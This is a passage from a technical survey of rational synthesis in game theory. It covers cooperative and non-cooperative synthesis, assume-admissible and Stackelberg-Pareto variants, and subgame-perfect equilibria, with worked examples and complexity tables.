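Their lower bound for the system's objective in the cooperative problem is less certain. In the 2022 paper, they state that the problem is EXPTIME-hard even if the graph and the agent's objective are fixed. The proof uses an alternating Turing machine, which has existential points, where one accepting continuation is enough, and universal points, where all continuations must accept. The system writes out a computation letter by letter and makes the existential choices, while the agent makes the universal ones. The system's objective is a correct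 computation that accepts, and the agent's is for the rejecting state to appear.

According to the proof, if the machine rejects its input, the agent can steer the play to the rejecting state. But the system does the writing, and φ₀ has to hold only on the outcome, so the designer can suggest one accepting branch and have the system write blanks forever if the agent leaves it. The rejecting state then never appears, and the agent gains nothing by deviating. A solution therefore exists whenever there is an accepting branch, even if the machine rejects.

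No other reduction can prove the claim for turn-based games unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME. If the graph and the agents' objectives are fixed, the list of situations from which each agent can win is also fixed. The remaining task is to find one path that satisfies φ₀ and avoids certain situations, which takes only polynomial space. The exponential time bound in the table is still correct, but the advantage over ordinary synthesis is larger than the paper states.

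### Simultaneous moves

In a concurrent game, several combinations of actions can lead from one vertex to the same next vertex. Suppose two agents each decide whether to call. If both call, the play goes to *connected*, where both win. If only one calls, it goes to *waiting*, and if neither calls, it goes to *idle*. Both agents lose in these two cases.

The play to *waiting* is never an equilibrium outcome, but no single agent is always the one to deviate. If agent 1 called, agent 2 would gain by calling too, and if agent 2 called, agent 1 would. A certificate for this play must therefore name both agents and cover both combinations of actions. Each label in Kupferman and Shenwald's certified trees for concurrent games has four parts:

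- the system's action;
- a table that lists, for every combination of the agents' actions, a better action for some of the agents and blanks for the rest;
- the set of losing agents that the table serves, which is empty if the system wins;
- one action for each agent, which together describe a particular equilibrium.

A concurrent game may have no equilibrium, so the last part proves that one exists. The automaton checks this equilibrium as it does in the cooperative problem.

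The number of possible tables creates a new difficulty. With two agents and three actions each, a table has nine entries. Each entry gives each agent one of three actions or a blank, so it can take 16 values, and there are 16⁹ tables, or about 69 billion. The emptiness test has to consider every label, and it would take time exponential in the size of the graph.

Kupferman and Shenwald avoid this by replacing each node with a chain that has one node for each combination of actions, so that each node holds only one entry of the table. In the example, one node with 69 billion possible tables becomes nine nodes, each with 16 possible entries. The running time is then polynomial in the graph again and doubly exponential in each objective, as in turn-based games.

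However, the proof does not account for the fact that players may not know who deviated, because Kupferman and Shenwald define strategies that depend only on the vertices visited. In the three-agent game from the comparison of verification tools, if the play does not reach c, agent 3 sends it to a or b but cannot tell whether agent 1 or agent 2 deviated. The play to c is therefore not an equilibrium outcome.

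Suppose the system has no choices and its goal is for the play to avoid c. Equilibria exist, and the system wins in all of them. But neither agent 1 nor agent 2 has a deviation that wins whatever agent 3 does, so the play to c has no certificate and the algorithm reports no solution. The algorithm finds only correct programs, but it can miss some of them.

The problem disappears if everyone sees everyone's actions. The designer can record the latest actions in the vertices, which enlarges the graph only polynomially, and each step then shows who deviated. The original definition, which has no game graph, already has this property because every history lists all the players' signals. The 2EXPTIME bound therefore holds for that problem.

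### Four kinds of player

The same method solves the general problem, which has both cooperative and non-cooperative agents and where only the cooperative ones receive a suggestion. Kupferman and Shenwald also allow *hostile* players, who try to make the system fail, and several *controllable* players, who run the designer's code. The controllable players act as one system whose objective is the conjunction of their individual ones. The system must win in every equilibrium that contains the designer's program and suggestions.

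For example, suppose a server controls d ("allow download") and r ("raise alarm"). Agent 1 is a device with the vendor's default software, which can send its reports on a secure channel (a) or an open one. Agent 2 is an independent client that controls u ("upload"), and an attacker controls j ("jam"). The objectives are

φ₀ = G F a ∧ G F u ∧ G (j → X r)

φ₁ = true

φ₂ = G F d

The server's goal is that reports are sent on the secure channel infinitely often, uploads happen infinitely often, and an alarm follows every attempt to jam. Its program allows a download exactly when agent 2 uploaded at the previous step, and raises the alarm exactly when the attacker jammed at the previous step. The designer suggests that agent 1 always use the secure channel.

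This is a solution. Agent 1 has no reason to leave the secure channel. Agent 2 can win by always uploading, so it wins in every equilibrium, and winning requires infinitely many uploads. The attacker cannot prevent the alarms, however often it jams.

No program would work if agent 1 were non-cooperative, because it might always use the open channel, which serves it equally well. No program would work if agent 2 were hostile either, because it would never upload.

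The 2022 paper treats a hostile player as an agent with the objective ¬φ₀, and the 2024 journal version lists hostile players among the additions to the definition. Translating a hostile player this way is exact when the other agents are non-cooperative and the game is turn-based, because the hostile player wins whenever its behaviour leads to a failure, so that behaviour is also part of an equilibrium.

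With cooperative agents, the translation can be too optimistic. Suppose the system's objective is F r, an attacker controls h, and agent 1 controls r and has the objective ¬h ∨ G ¬r. The designer suggests that agent 1 turn on r at step 1 whatever happens. If the attacker leaves h off at step 0, agent 1 wins and the profile is an equilibrium. If the attacker turns h on, agent 1 would do better by never turning on r, so the profile is not an equilibrium and the definition excludes it. The suggestion therefore counts as a solution. But a real attacker can turn on h to give agent 1 a reason to abandon the suggestion, and then the system fails.

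## Other models of rational behaviour (2014–2024)

A cooperative solution can fail even if no attacker interferes and every agent still achieves its own goal. Bloem and colleagues objected in 2014 that such a solution guarantees nothing once an agent switches to another strategy that serves it equally well. They find this unsatisfactory for modular design, where one team may replace a component with any other that meets the same specification.

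### Guarantees that survive a change of strategy

Bloem and colleagues use an example with two processes that each control one signal. Suppose the agent controls a and the system controls s, with the objectives

φ₁ = G F a ∧ G (a → X ¬a)

φ₀ = G ((X s) ↔ a) ∧ G (¬s → X s)

The agent must turn a on infinitely often, but never at two steps in a row. The system must repeat a with a delay of one step, and s must never be off at two steps in a row.

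The cooperative problem has a solution in which both the system and the agent win. The system turns s on at step 0 and copies a from then on, and the designer suggests that the agent turn a on at every second step. But the agent also wins if it turns a on only at every third step. In that case the system loses no matter what its program does, because copying a leaves s off twice in a row.

*Assume-guarantee synthesis*, which Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger introduced in 2007, excludes such solutions. A pair of strategies (π₀, π₁) must meet three conditions:

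- The outcome satisfies both φ₀ and φ₁.
- Every play that π₀ allows satisfies φ₁ → φ₀.
- Every play that π₁ allows satisfies φ₀ → φ₁.

Each player's strategy therefore works as long as the other player still achieves its own goal. The first condition stops a player from satisfying its implication just by making the other fail. The example has no assume-guarantee solution. If φ₀ had only its first part, copying a would be enough, because it works with every agent.

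For two players, the assume-guarantee solutions are exactly the *secure equilibria* in which both players win. A secure equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium between players who care first about achieving their own objective and second about making the other player fail. When both win, a player could gain only by deviating so that it still wins but the other loses, which the two implications rule out. Every assume-guarantee solution is also a cooperative solution, since a player who wins has no reason to deviate.

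*Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, 2015) compares two versions for more players. In the weaker one, a player must win whenever *all* the others win. In the stronger one, also called a doomsday equilibrium, a player must win whenever *at least one* other player wins. Suppose agent 1 sets a signal p and wins whatever happens, while agent 2 and the system both win if agent 2's signal q equals p at step 0. The profile in which both agents turn their signals on meets the weaker version. It fails the stronger one because agent 1 could leave p off and still win while making the other two lose.

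Non-cooperative synthesis answers part of the objection. If all the agents achieve their goals, none can gain by deviating, so they are in equilibrium and a non-cooperative solution ensures that the system wins too. With a single agent that can win, this is the condition φ₁ → φ₀ from assume-guarantee synthesis, and the designer need not suggest anything.

The protection is weaker with several agents. In the game with p and q, every program is a non-cooperative solution because agent 2 matches p in every equilibrium. If agent 1 then changes p, agent 1 still wins, but agent 2 no longer matches p and the system loses. The definition allows this because it covers only equilibria, and the new profile is not one.

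### Ruling out only bad strategies

All these definitions except ordinary synthesis need the players to arrive at a suitable combination of strategies. Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur instead assume only that each player uses an *admissible* strategy, which is one that no other strategy dominates. A strategy σ′ *dominates* σ if it wins against every combination of the other players' strategies that σ wins against, and against at least one that σ loses against.

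Every dominant strategy is admissible, but an admissible strategy need not be dominant, since two admissible strategies may each win where the other loses. In turn-based games with the objectives used here, an admissible strategy always exists, while a dominant one may not.

An example simplified from *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues, 2015) shows how the assumption helps. The system starts at vertex 1 and can move to 2 or to a dead end, 5. At 2, the agent chooses whether to stay or move to 3. From 3, the play alternates between 3 and 4 forever. The system's goal is to visit 4 infinitely often, and the agent's goal is to visit 3 infinitely often.

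The system has no winning strategy, because the agent could stay at 2. The system could satisfy φ₁ → φ₀ by moving to 5, but this is useless because both lose there. Admissibility excludes both behaviours. Moving to 2 dominates moving to 5, because moving to 2 sometimes wins and moving to 5 always loses. For the same reason, the agent's strategy of moving on to 3 dominates staying at 2 forever. The system therefore moves to 2 and wins against every admissible strategy of the agent.

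*Assume-admissible synthesis* looks for an admissible strategy for each player that wins against all admissible strategies of the others. If every player uses such a strategy, everyone wins, because each player's opponents are then using admissible strategies.

The condition on one player's strategy does not depend on which strategies the others have chosen, so any combination of qualifying strategies works. Brenguier and colleagues call this property rectangularity. It lets different teams choose their components independently and replace them later. Nash equilibria lack this property, as the channel game showed.

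The method also takes polynomial time for Büchi objectives, for which non-cooperative synthesis is PSPACE-complete. For Muller objectives, its synthesis problem is PSPACE-complete. A related approach repeatedly removes dominated strategies, because once each player knows that the others will avoid certain strategies, more of its own may become dominated. Bloem and colleagues point out that this requires the goals and rationality of all players to be common knowledge.

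### Agents who do not know the program

*Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (2017) extends assume-admissible synthesis to simultaneous moves, so the method can be compared with rational synthesis on the channel game. In that game, every program was a non-cooperative solution if the system only needed the two agents to match infinitely often.

Under admissibility, no program works. Always picking A is admissible because, for every strategy that departs from it, some possible partner keeps picking A as long as the agent does but mismatches the agent after the departure. Always picking B is admissible too, so the agents may never match. For agents who cannot communicate, this negative answer is more realistic than the positive one.

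Rational synthesis and assume-admissible synthesis give different results for the two file-sharers. In rational synthesis, the agent responds to a program it knows, so tit for tat gives it a reason to upload. Assume-admissible synthesis compares the agent's strategies against *every* program the system might run. Always trying to download and never uploading is admissible, because some possible program uploads only to machines that never upload. The system loses against this agent whatever it does, so assume-admissible synthesis finds no solution.

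An assume-admissible solution needs neither coordination nor a published program, but it lacks the main advantage of publishing one, which is that the designer can change what is in the agents' interest. It suits components that different teams develop in parallel, but is less suitable for a server whose behaviour is documented before anyone writes a client.

### An environment with several goals

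Nash equilibrium treats agents as isolated individuals, which makes little sense if they belong to one organisation or can make agreements.

In *Stackelberg-Pareto Synthesis (full version)*, Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines (2021) treat the whole environment as one player with t goals. The system first announces and commits to a strategy π₀, which makes this what economists call a Stackelberg game. Each play that π₀ allows satisfies some set of the environment's goals. A set is *Pareto-optimal* if no other play that π₀ allows satisfies all the same goals and at least one more. The strategy π₀ is a solution if the system wins on every play whose set of satisfied goals is Pareto-optimal.

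If the environment has only one goal, this is non-cooperative synthesis with one agent. With more goals, the two problems come apart in both directions:

- The file-sharing network with the fixed download rule has no solution for Nash equilibrium but has one here, as it did under 2-resilience. If the server allows every permitted download, the only Pareto-optimal result is that both agents win, and the system then wins too.
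- Suppose agent 2 chooses between an ending where it wins together with the system and one where only agent 1 wins. In every Nash equilibrium, agent 2 chooses the first. But both endings are Pareto-optimal, so an environment that serves both agents might choose the second. Only the Nash version has a solution.

Brihaye, Bruyère and Reghem (2023), in *Stackelberg-Pareto Synthesis with Quantitative Reachability Objectives*, therefore call the two problems incomparable. The second case also shows how cautious the Pareto assumption is, since it allows the environment to sacrifice any goal for any other, and even to settle for one goal when it could have satisfied two others.

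Bruyère and colleagues illustrate the definition with a game in which the environment has three goals:

1. The environment can end the play immediately and satisfy only goal 3, or continue.
2. If it continues, it can end the play and satisfy only goal 1, or move to a vertex s, which satisfies goal 2.
3. The system owns s. It can end the play, which adds goal 1, or move to a vertex r.
4. At r, the environment can end the play, which adds goal 3, or return to s.

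The system wins if it ends the play at s or if the environment ends it at r.

| The system's program at s | Possible sets of satisfied goals | Pareto-optimal sets | Does the program work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| always move to r | {1}, {2}, {3}, {2, 3} | {1}, {2, 3} | no, the system loses at {1} |
| always end the play | {1}, {3}, {1, 2} | {3}, {1, 2} | no, the system loses at {3} |
| move to r first, end the play on the second visit | {1}, {3}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {2, 3} | yes |

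The last program works because it offers the environment a better alternative to each of the two endings the system wants to avoid. It needs memory because it acts differently on the two visits to s.

### An algorithm based on announcing the best results

Whether a result is Pareto-optimal can depend on what the program allows in a quite different part of the graph, which is difficult for an algorithm to handle. Bruyère and colleagues do so with a zero-sum game between Prover, who defends a program, and Challenger, who attacks it.

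Prover first announces a collection P of sets of goals, none of which contains another, as the Pareto-optimal results of the program. Prover must then show that the program allows a play for each set in P. The position of the game therefore includes a collection W of the sets in P for which Prover must still show a play on the current path. Initially, W equals P.

At a system vertex, Prover picks the system's move. At an environment vertex, Prover divides W between the successors, and Challenger picks the successor where the play continues. (A preliminary step reduces the number of successors of each vertex to at most two.) Eventually W stops changing, and Prover wins in either of these cases:

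- W contains a single set, the play satisfies exactly the goals in that set, and the system wins.
- W is empty, and either the play satisfies exactly the goals in some member of P and the system wins, or it satisfies a proper subset of some member of P.

In the example, Prover announces {1, 2} and {2, 3} and assigns both to the path that leads to s and r. At r, Prover assigns {2, 3} to the ending and {1, 2} to the return to s. If Challenger leaves this path early and ends the play with only goal 3, Prover wins because W is empty and {3} is a proper subset of {2, 3}.

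The size of this game is doubly exponential in the number of goals but only polynomial in the number of vertices. For reachability objectives, the problem is therefore *fixed-parameter tractable*: if t is fixed, an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, and the degree of the polynomial does not depend on t. For parity objectives, the number of colours also has to be fixed.

Whether this helps in practice depends on constants. For three goals, the published bound allows about 270 million positions per vertex. But it counts all 256 collections of sets as possible choices of P, and only 20 of them meet the requirement that no set contains another. Counting only those 20 and dividing W into disjoint parts leaves fewer than 4,000 positions per vertex. Even with the restriction on P, six goals allow almost 8 million choices of P.

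### From set cover to NEXPTIME

If t is part of the input, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete for both reachability and parity objectives. Bruyère and colleagues prove membership in NEXPTIME by showing that every solvable game has a solution with at most exponentially many memory states. There are at most 2^t Pareto-optimal sets, and the program needs one demonstration play for each. It can skip cycles in these plays that make no progress. If the environment deviates from the plays, the program switches to a punishing strategy, which ensures that the system wins or that the environment satisfies only a proper subset of a Pareto-optimal set. An algorithm can guess such a program and check it in exponential time.

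The lower bound comes from the set-cover problem, here with a limit of k sets. The environment has one goal per element and one extra goal. It first chooses between two parts of the graph:

- In the left part, it picks an element and satisfies only that element's goal. The system loses.
- In the right part, it satisfies the extra goal and picks one of k branches. The system answers with one of the given sets, which satisfies the goals of all its elements. The system wins.

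The program works only if every result on the left is worse for the environment than some result on the right, which happens exactly when the k sets that the program picks cover all the elements. The graph is a tree apart from the loops at its ends, so the problem is NP-hard even for reachability objectives on trees. On trees it is also in NP, because each vertex has only one history, so an algorithm can guess one move per vertex.

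In a general graph, exponentially many paths can lead to the same vertex, and the program may choose differently after each one. Bruyère and colleagues use this to encode a set-cover problem in which short Boolean formulas describe exponentially many elements and sets. This version of set cover is NEXPTIME-complete.

*Stackelberg-Pareto Synthesis (Extended Version)* (Bruyère, Fievet and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to the other classes of objective. The table compares its results with those for non-cooperative synthesis with Nash equilibria and any number of agents.

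| Objectives | Nash responses | Pareto responses |
|---|---|---|
| Büchi | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Co-Büchi | PSPACE-complete | in NEXPTIME, NP-hard |
| Reachability, safety | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Parity, Streett, Rabin, Muller | in EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard | NEXPTIME-complete |

Replacing many selfish agents with one cooperative environment makes the problem harder for reachability and safety objectives, unless PSPACE equals NEXPTIME, and easier for Büchi objectives, unless NP equals PSPACE.

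### Costs to reach a target

Brihaye and colleagues add non-negative weights to the edges. The cost of a target is the total weight up to the first visit, or infinity if the play never visits it. The environment has several targets and accepts any combination of costs in which it cannot lower one target's cost without raising another's. The system has to reach its own target at a cost of at most B.

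Weights can help the system by breaking ties. In one example, the environment can reach its first and third targets by two routes, only one of which passes through the system's target. If only the targets the environment reaches matter, both routes are equally good, and the system has no solution. With weights, the route through the system's target has the lower weight, so the environment takes it.

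Elsewhere in the same game, the system deliberately wastes one step. Without the delay, the environment could reach its first target at a cost of 3 on a route where the system loses. The delay raises that cost to 4. On the good route, the environment can also reach its first target at a cost of 4, and it reaches its third target as well.

The problem remains NEXPTIME-complete. The main new step in the proof is to show that if a solution exists, there is one whose finite Pareto-optimal costs are at most exponential in the input size.

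Bruyère and colleagues compare Nash and Pareto responses directly in *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*. In their example, every edge costs 1. Agent 1 starts and moves to v₁ or v₂. The system owns v₁ and can move to v₂ or v₃. Agent 2 owns v₂ and can move to v₄ or v₅. The targets are v₃ and v₄ for the system, v₃ and v₅ for agent 1, and v₁ and v₄ for agent 2. If the system moves from v₁ to v₂, there are four possible paths:

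| Path | Cost for agent 1 | Cost for agent 2 | Cost for the system | Nash outcome? | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start, v₂, v₅ | 2 | ∞ | ∞ | no | yes |
| start, v₁, v₂, v₅ | 3 | 1 | ∞ | yes | yes |
| start, v₁, v₂, v₄ | ∞ | 1 | 3 | yes | no |
| start, v₂, v₄ | ∞ | 2 | 2 | yes | no |

The first path is not a Nash outcome because agent 2 would gain by moving to v₄. The last path is a Nash outcome, although both agents would prefer the second. With a bound of 2, this program works for a designer who can suggest a Nash equilibrium but not for one who faces a cooperating environment. Moving from v₁ to v₃ works in both models because the only rational response then gives the system a cost of 2.

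The complexity also depends on the model:

| Problem with costs | Nash responses | Pareto responses |
|---|---|---|
| Check one program | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check all programs that a machine allows | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Cooperative synthesis | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Non-cooperative synthesis | NP-complete for one agent, EXPTIME-hard for two or more | NEXPTIME-complete if all players share the same weights, NEXPTIME-hard otherwise |

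Π₂ᵖ contains the complements of the problems in Σ₂ᵖ. Checking a program is harder with Pareto responses because a counterexample requires the algorithm to find a path on which the system's cost is too high and also establish that no other path is better for the environment. The second task is itself a coNP problem.

The conference version of the paper claimed PSPACE-hardness for non-cooperative synthesis with a single agent and Nash responses. The reduction was flawed because the agent can deviate at an earlier choice, and the corrected version proves NP-completeness. With two or more agents, nobody has shown that the problem is decidable. If weights can be negative, non-cooperative synthesis is undecidable for both kinds of response.

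## Agents who ignore empty threats: subgame-perfect equilibrium (2021–2025)

When both players in the ultimatum game are agents, a design can also fail because it relies on an empty threat to reject an uneven split and leave both with nothing. Suppose they divide a dollar in whole cents, and a designer suggests that player 1 demand 50 cents and player 2 reject any larger demand. This is a Nash equilibrium, and a similar threat supports every other split. But if player 1 demands 99 cents anyway, player 2 loses a cent by rejecting. Player 1 therefore keeps at least 99 cents in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the designer's suggestion fails.

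### A program that works under only one notion

The same thing happens on a small game graph:

- At vertex 1, agent 1 sends a request, which moves the play to 2, or stays silent, which ends it at *idle*.
- At vertex 2, agent 2 forwards the request to 3 or drops it, which ends the play at *dropped*.
- At vertex 3, the system answers or refuses, and the play ends at *answered* or *refused*.

Both agents want the play to end at *answered*. Their choices come from an example in *On the Complexity of SPEs in Parity Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2021), and the system's vertex is added here.

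Suppose the system also wants *answered*, and its program always answers. The agents are in a Nash equilibrium if agent 1 stays silent and agent 2 plans to drop any request, because agent 1 would lose either way and agent 2 never gets to move. The program therefore fails the non-cooperative test for Nash equilibrium. No other program passes, because refusing is no better.

In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, agent 2 has to forward any request it receives, because that is how it wins. Agent 1 then wins by sending a request. So the program that always answers works in every such equilibrium.

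Now suppose that the system's goal is *idle* and the designer can make suggestions. With the answering program, suggesting "stay silent" and "drop any request" works for Nash equilibrium but not for subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the designer makes the program refuse instead, neither agent can win, so silence is subgame-perfect. A designer who needs a threat should therefore build it into the program, which will carry it out regardless, rather than suggest it to an agent.

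Like resilience, subgame perfection leaves fewer equilibria, which makes cooperative synthesis harder and non-cooperative synthesis easier. But it rules out only equilibria that depend on empty threats. In the file-sharing network with a fixed download rule, the profile in which neither agent ever uploads is still a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because after any history, neither agent could gain by uploading alone.

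The stricter notion also assumes more about what the agents know. Agent 1 has a reason to send a request only if it knows that agent 2 wants an answer and expects agent 2 to act on that wish.

### Why backward induction is unavailable

In the request game, we can easily find the subgame-perfect equilibrium by backward induction, working back from the system's move at 3 to agent 2's choice and then agent 1's. This method needs a last move to start from, and a play on a graph with cycles may not have one.

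Suppose two agents take turns, and each can stop the game or pass. An agent wins if the other stops, and both lose if they pass forever. Whether agent 1 should expect to win by passing depends on what agent 2 will do next, which depends on what agent 1 will do after that, and so on. There is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which agent 1 always stops and agent 2 always passes, and another with the roles reversed.

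Checking one move at a time is also not enough to establish a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose an agent can stay at a vertex or leave it for good, and wins only by staying forever. If its strategy is to leave after every history, changing finitely many moves only delays its departure, so it can gain only by changing infinitely many. *The Weak Negotiation Function* (Brice, 2026) studies *weak* subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing finitely many moves. Checking single moves is enough for this weaker notion, so always leaving is a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium, but not a subgame-perfect one.

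### Requirements that agents can credibly enforce

In a Nash equilibrium, an agent that loses never passes through its winning region, the set of vertices from which it could have won whatever the others did. Subgame-perfect equilibrium also requires the others' punishments to be rational, which limits what they can do, so an agent may be able to win from more vertices.

*Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games* (2021), by the same three authors as the parity paper, handles this with *requirements*. In win-or-lose games, a requirement labels each vertex 0 or 1, where 1 means that the vertex's owner accepts only plays it wins. A play is *consistent* with the requirement if every player who owns a vertex labelled 1 along the play wins.

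The labels come from a repeated calculation called negotiation:

1. Label every vertex 0, so that every play is consistent.
2. Change a vertex's label to 1 if its owner can win from there against all punishments that are consistent with the current labels.
3. Repeat step 2 until no label changes.

In the first round, every punishment is allowed, so the vertices labelled 1 are those in their owner's winning region. The consistent plays are then exactly the Nash outcomes. When the labels stop changing, the consistent plays are exactly the outcomes of subgame-perfect equilibria.

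In the request game with the answering program, the first round labels vertex 2 with 1 because agent 2 can win by forwarding the request. Vertex 1 keeps the label 0 because agent 2 might drop the request. In the second round, dropping the request is no longer consistent with the label at vertex 2. Agent 1 can therefore win by sending a request, so vertex 1 also gets the label 1. The play to *idle*, which was still consistent after the first round, is now inconsistent.

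Brice traces the idea to two earlier procedures. A 2017 procedure labelled histories instead of vertices and could require solving infinitely many games. A 2019 algorithm was for players who want to reach targets quickly. Treating a round of labelling as a mathematical function made it possible to look for its fixed points, the labellings that another round leaves unchanged, without going through all the rounds.

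### The cooperative problem is NP-complete

Brice and colleagues show that an algorithm can use any labelling that is a fixed point, not just the one that negotiation produces, because every play consistent with such a labelling is an equilibrium outcome. A nondeterministic algorithm can therefore guess a labelling and a lasso, then check that the labelling is a fixed point and that the lasso is consistent with it.

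The difficult part is confirming the labels that are 0. If agent i owns a vertex labelled 0, the others must be able to make i lose without violating any requirement. Brice and colleagues test this with a two-player game. Prover proposes a consistent play from the vertex. Challenger, acting for agent i, either accepts the play or leaves it at one of i's vertices, and Prover then proposes a new play from there. Challenger wins if agent i wins the resulting play.

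Prover can always propose the same lasso from the same vertex, and the lasso's length is at most n³ + 2n² on a graph with n vertices. So a complete strategy for Prover is a list of n short lassos. An algorithm can guess the list and check in polynomial time that Challenger cannot beat it.

This result covers equilibria in which every player must be rational, whereas the system in rational synthesis needs no incentive. Giving the system the objective "true" removes its incentive. The objective φ₀ then goes to an added player that owns no vertices and must win. The cooperative problem for parity objectives is therefore in NP, which improves on the earlier bound of EXPTIME.

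It is also NP-hard, even for co-Büchi objectives. The proof adapts Ummels's game in which the system chooses literals and agents can escape to a sink. An agent that escapes always wins, so its threat to escape is credible.

The cooperative problem for parity objectives thus remains NP-complete when subgame-perfect equilibrium replaces Nash equilibrium. Brice and colleagues solve it in polynomial time when the number of players p and the number of colours m are both fixed, but the running time includes a factor of 2^(2^(pm)). For three players and two colours, this factor is 2^64, or about 18 billion billion.

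Checking a given program is also equally hard under Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* proves that the problem is coNP-complete for parity objectives in both cases. *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (2026) studies subgame perfection for preferences defined by automata.

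### Two provers and a challenger

In the non-cooperative problem, the system's program must win against every subgame-perfect response. At least one such response always exists in turn-based parity and reachability games, so a program cannot succeed merely because the agents have no equilibrium. The history-variable formula in Strategy Logic already gave an algorithm, but it takes triply exponential time even with a fixed number of agents. Bruyère, Raskin, Reynouard and Van Den Bogaard developed a faster one in *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives*, first posted in December 2024.

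They turn the problem into a game with three players. Prover 1 proposes the system's program. Challenger proposes a response by the agents in which the system loses. Prover 2 tries to show that the response is not an equilibrium or that the system wins after all. They move a token on the original graph as follows:

1. Challenger announces which players will win. The announcement must say that the system loses.
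2. At a system vertex, Prover 1 chooses the next edge.
3. At a vertex of agent i, Challenger proposes an edge. Prover 2 accepts it or overrides it with another edge, which represents a deviation by agent i.
4. After an override, Challenger announces the winners again. The new announcement may change the results of the other players, but it can't change agent i from a loser to a winner.

The result depends on how often Prover 2 overrides proposals:

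| Overrides | Who wins |
|---|---|
| finitely many | Challenger if the last announcement is correct for every player, otherwise the provers |
| infinitely many, but only one agent i is overridden infinitely often | the provers if agent i wins although Challenger keeps announcing that it loses, otherwise Challenger |
| at least two agents are overridden infinitely often | Challenger |

The last row reflects that an equilibrium has to withstand deviations by only one agent at a time. Prover 2 may still override several agents finitely often to reach the history where it wants to test the response.

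Bruyère and colleagues prove that the provers can win exactly when the non-cooperative problem has a solution. Suppose first that Prover 1's program is a solution, and consider Challenger's response:

- **The response is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.** The system then wins if everyone follows it. Prover 2 accepts every proposal, and the announcement that the system loses is wrong.
- **The response is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium.** After some history, an agent i would lose by following the response but could win by deviating. Prover 2 steers the play to that history. If Challenger announces there that i wins, Prover 2 accepts all further proposals and i loses. If Challenger announces that i loses, Prover 2 carries out the deviation and i wins. The announcement is wrong in both cases.

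If the program is not a solution, there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the system loses. Challenger plays this equilibrium and always announces the true results, so no override can produce a better result for the deviating agent than the one Challenger announced.

In the request game, suppose Prover 1 answers at vertex 3 and Challenger proposes that agent 1 stay silent, announcing that everyone loses. Prover 2 overrides this and sends a request, after which Challenger must still announce that agent 1 loses. If Challenger then proposes forwarding the request, Prover 2 accepts and agent 1 wins. If Challenger proposes dropping it and announces that agent 2 wins, Prover 2 accepts and agent 2 loses. If Challenger proposes dropping it and announces that agent 2 loses, Prover 2 exposes the empty threat by overriding again and forwarding the request. Challenger may now announce that agent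 1 wins, but it must still announce that agent 2 loses, even though agent 2 now wins.

### Why Prover 1 must not see the argument

A program reacts only to what happens on the original graph. If Prover 1 could also see Challenger's proposals and announcements, it could behave differently after the same history, so it would not represent a single program.

Suppose a game has one decision, in which the system moves to x or y. An agent wins only at x, and the system loses at both, so no program works. But if Prover 1 could see Challenger's announcement, it would always win by moving to y when Challenger announced that the agent wins and to x otherwise.

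Bruyère and colleagues therefore let Prover 1 see only the vertices of the original graph and the edges the play takes. Challenger also makes an announcement when Prover 2 accepts a proposal, but it must repeat its previous announcement. If Challenger made announcements only after Prover 2 overrode a proposal, Prover 1 could tell from the extra step that this had happened.

### From three players to an ordinary parity game

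Three-player games with hidden information are undecidable in general, but this one is solvable because only Prover 1 lacks information and the two provers share a goal. Bruyère and colleagues simplify it in three steps.

A small automaton records which agent Prover 2 last overrode and whether the last two overrides concerned different agents. With this information, the provers' objective can be rewritten as a Rabin objective.

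**Merging the provers.** A single Prover replaces both but sees only what Prover 1 could see, so it must react to proposals without knowing them. It does this by naming a table that lists a reaction to every possible combination of proposal and announcement, and the rules of the game apply the correct entry.

Such tables are sufficient because Prover 2 never needs to remember earlier proposals or announcements. Once Prover 1's strategy is fixed, Prover 2 and Challenger play a two-player game in which both see everything. Because the game has a Rabin objective, if Prover 2 can win, it can win with a strategy that depends only on the current position and on what Prover 1 has seen.

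The new game removes the hidden information by keeping a list of all the hidden situations compatible with what Prover has seen. A deterministic parity automaton checks that Prover would win in all of them. The result is a two-player parity game, and a winning strategy for Prover contains a program for the system.

With k agents, there are 2^(k+1) possible announcements, so the number of hidden situations is exponential in k and the number of sets of these situations is doubly exponential. The algorithm takes time exponential in the numbers of vertices and colours and doubly exponential in k. With a fixed number of agents, the resulting program needs at most exponentially many memory states, and some games require that many.

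### How the bounds compare with those for Nash equilibrium

The table sets the published results for non-cooperative synthesis beside the Nash bounds from the section on game graphs.

| Objectives | Agents | Nash equilibrium | Subgame-perfect equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | any number | in EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard | in 2EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard |
| Parity | fixed number | in PSPACE, NP-hard and coNP-hard | in EXPTIME, NP-hard and coNP-hard |
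| Reachability | any number | PSPACE-complete | in 2EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard |
| Reachability | fixed number | PTIME-complete | in PTIME |

The lower bounds for Nash equilibrium also hold for subgame-perfect equilibrium because the games in those proofs do not depend on empty threats. In the game for quantified Boolean formulas, if a Nash outcome ends at a literal, every agent achieves its goal except one, which never had a chance to move. The agents can then respond to any deviation by playing an arbitrary subgame-perfect equilibrium of the remaining game.

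The NP-hardness proof for two agents works in a similar way. The system plays against the agents in a game where each agent has its own parity objective, and either agent can leave for a sink where everyone wins. The system wins only at the sink. A play that never reaches the sink is an equilibrium outcome only if both agents achieve their parity objectives. After any deviation, the agents can go to the sink, and it is in their own interest to do so.

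Reachability is easier with a fixed number of agents because Prover always knows the current vertex and is uncertain only about the proposals, announcements and overrides. If each vertex has at most two outgoing edges, which is easy to arrange, the number of hidden situations does not depend on the size of the graph.

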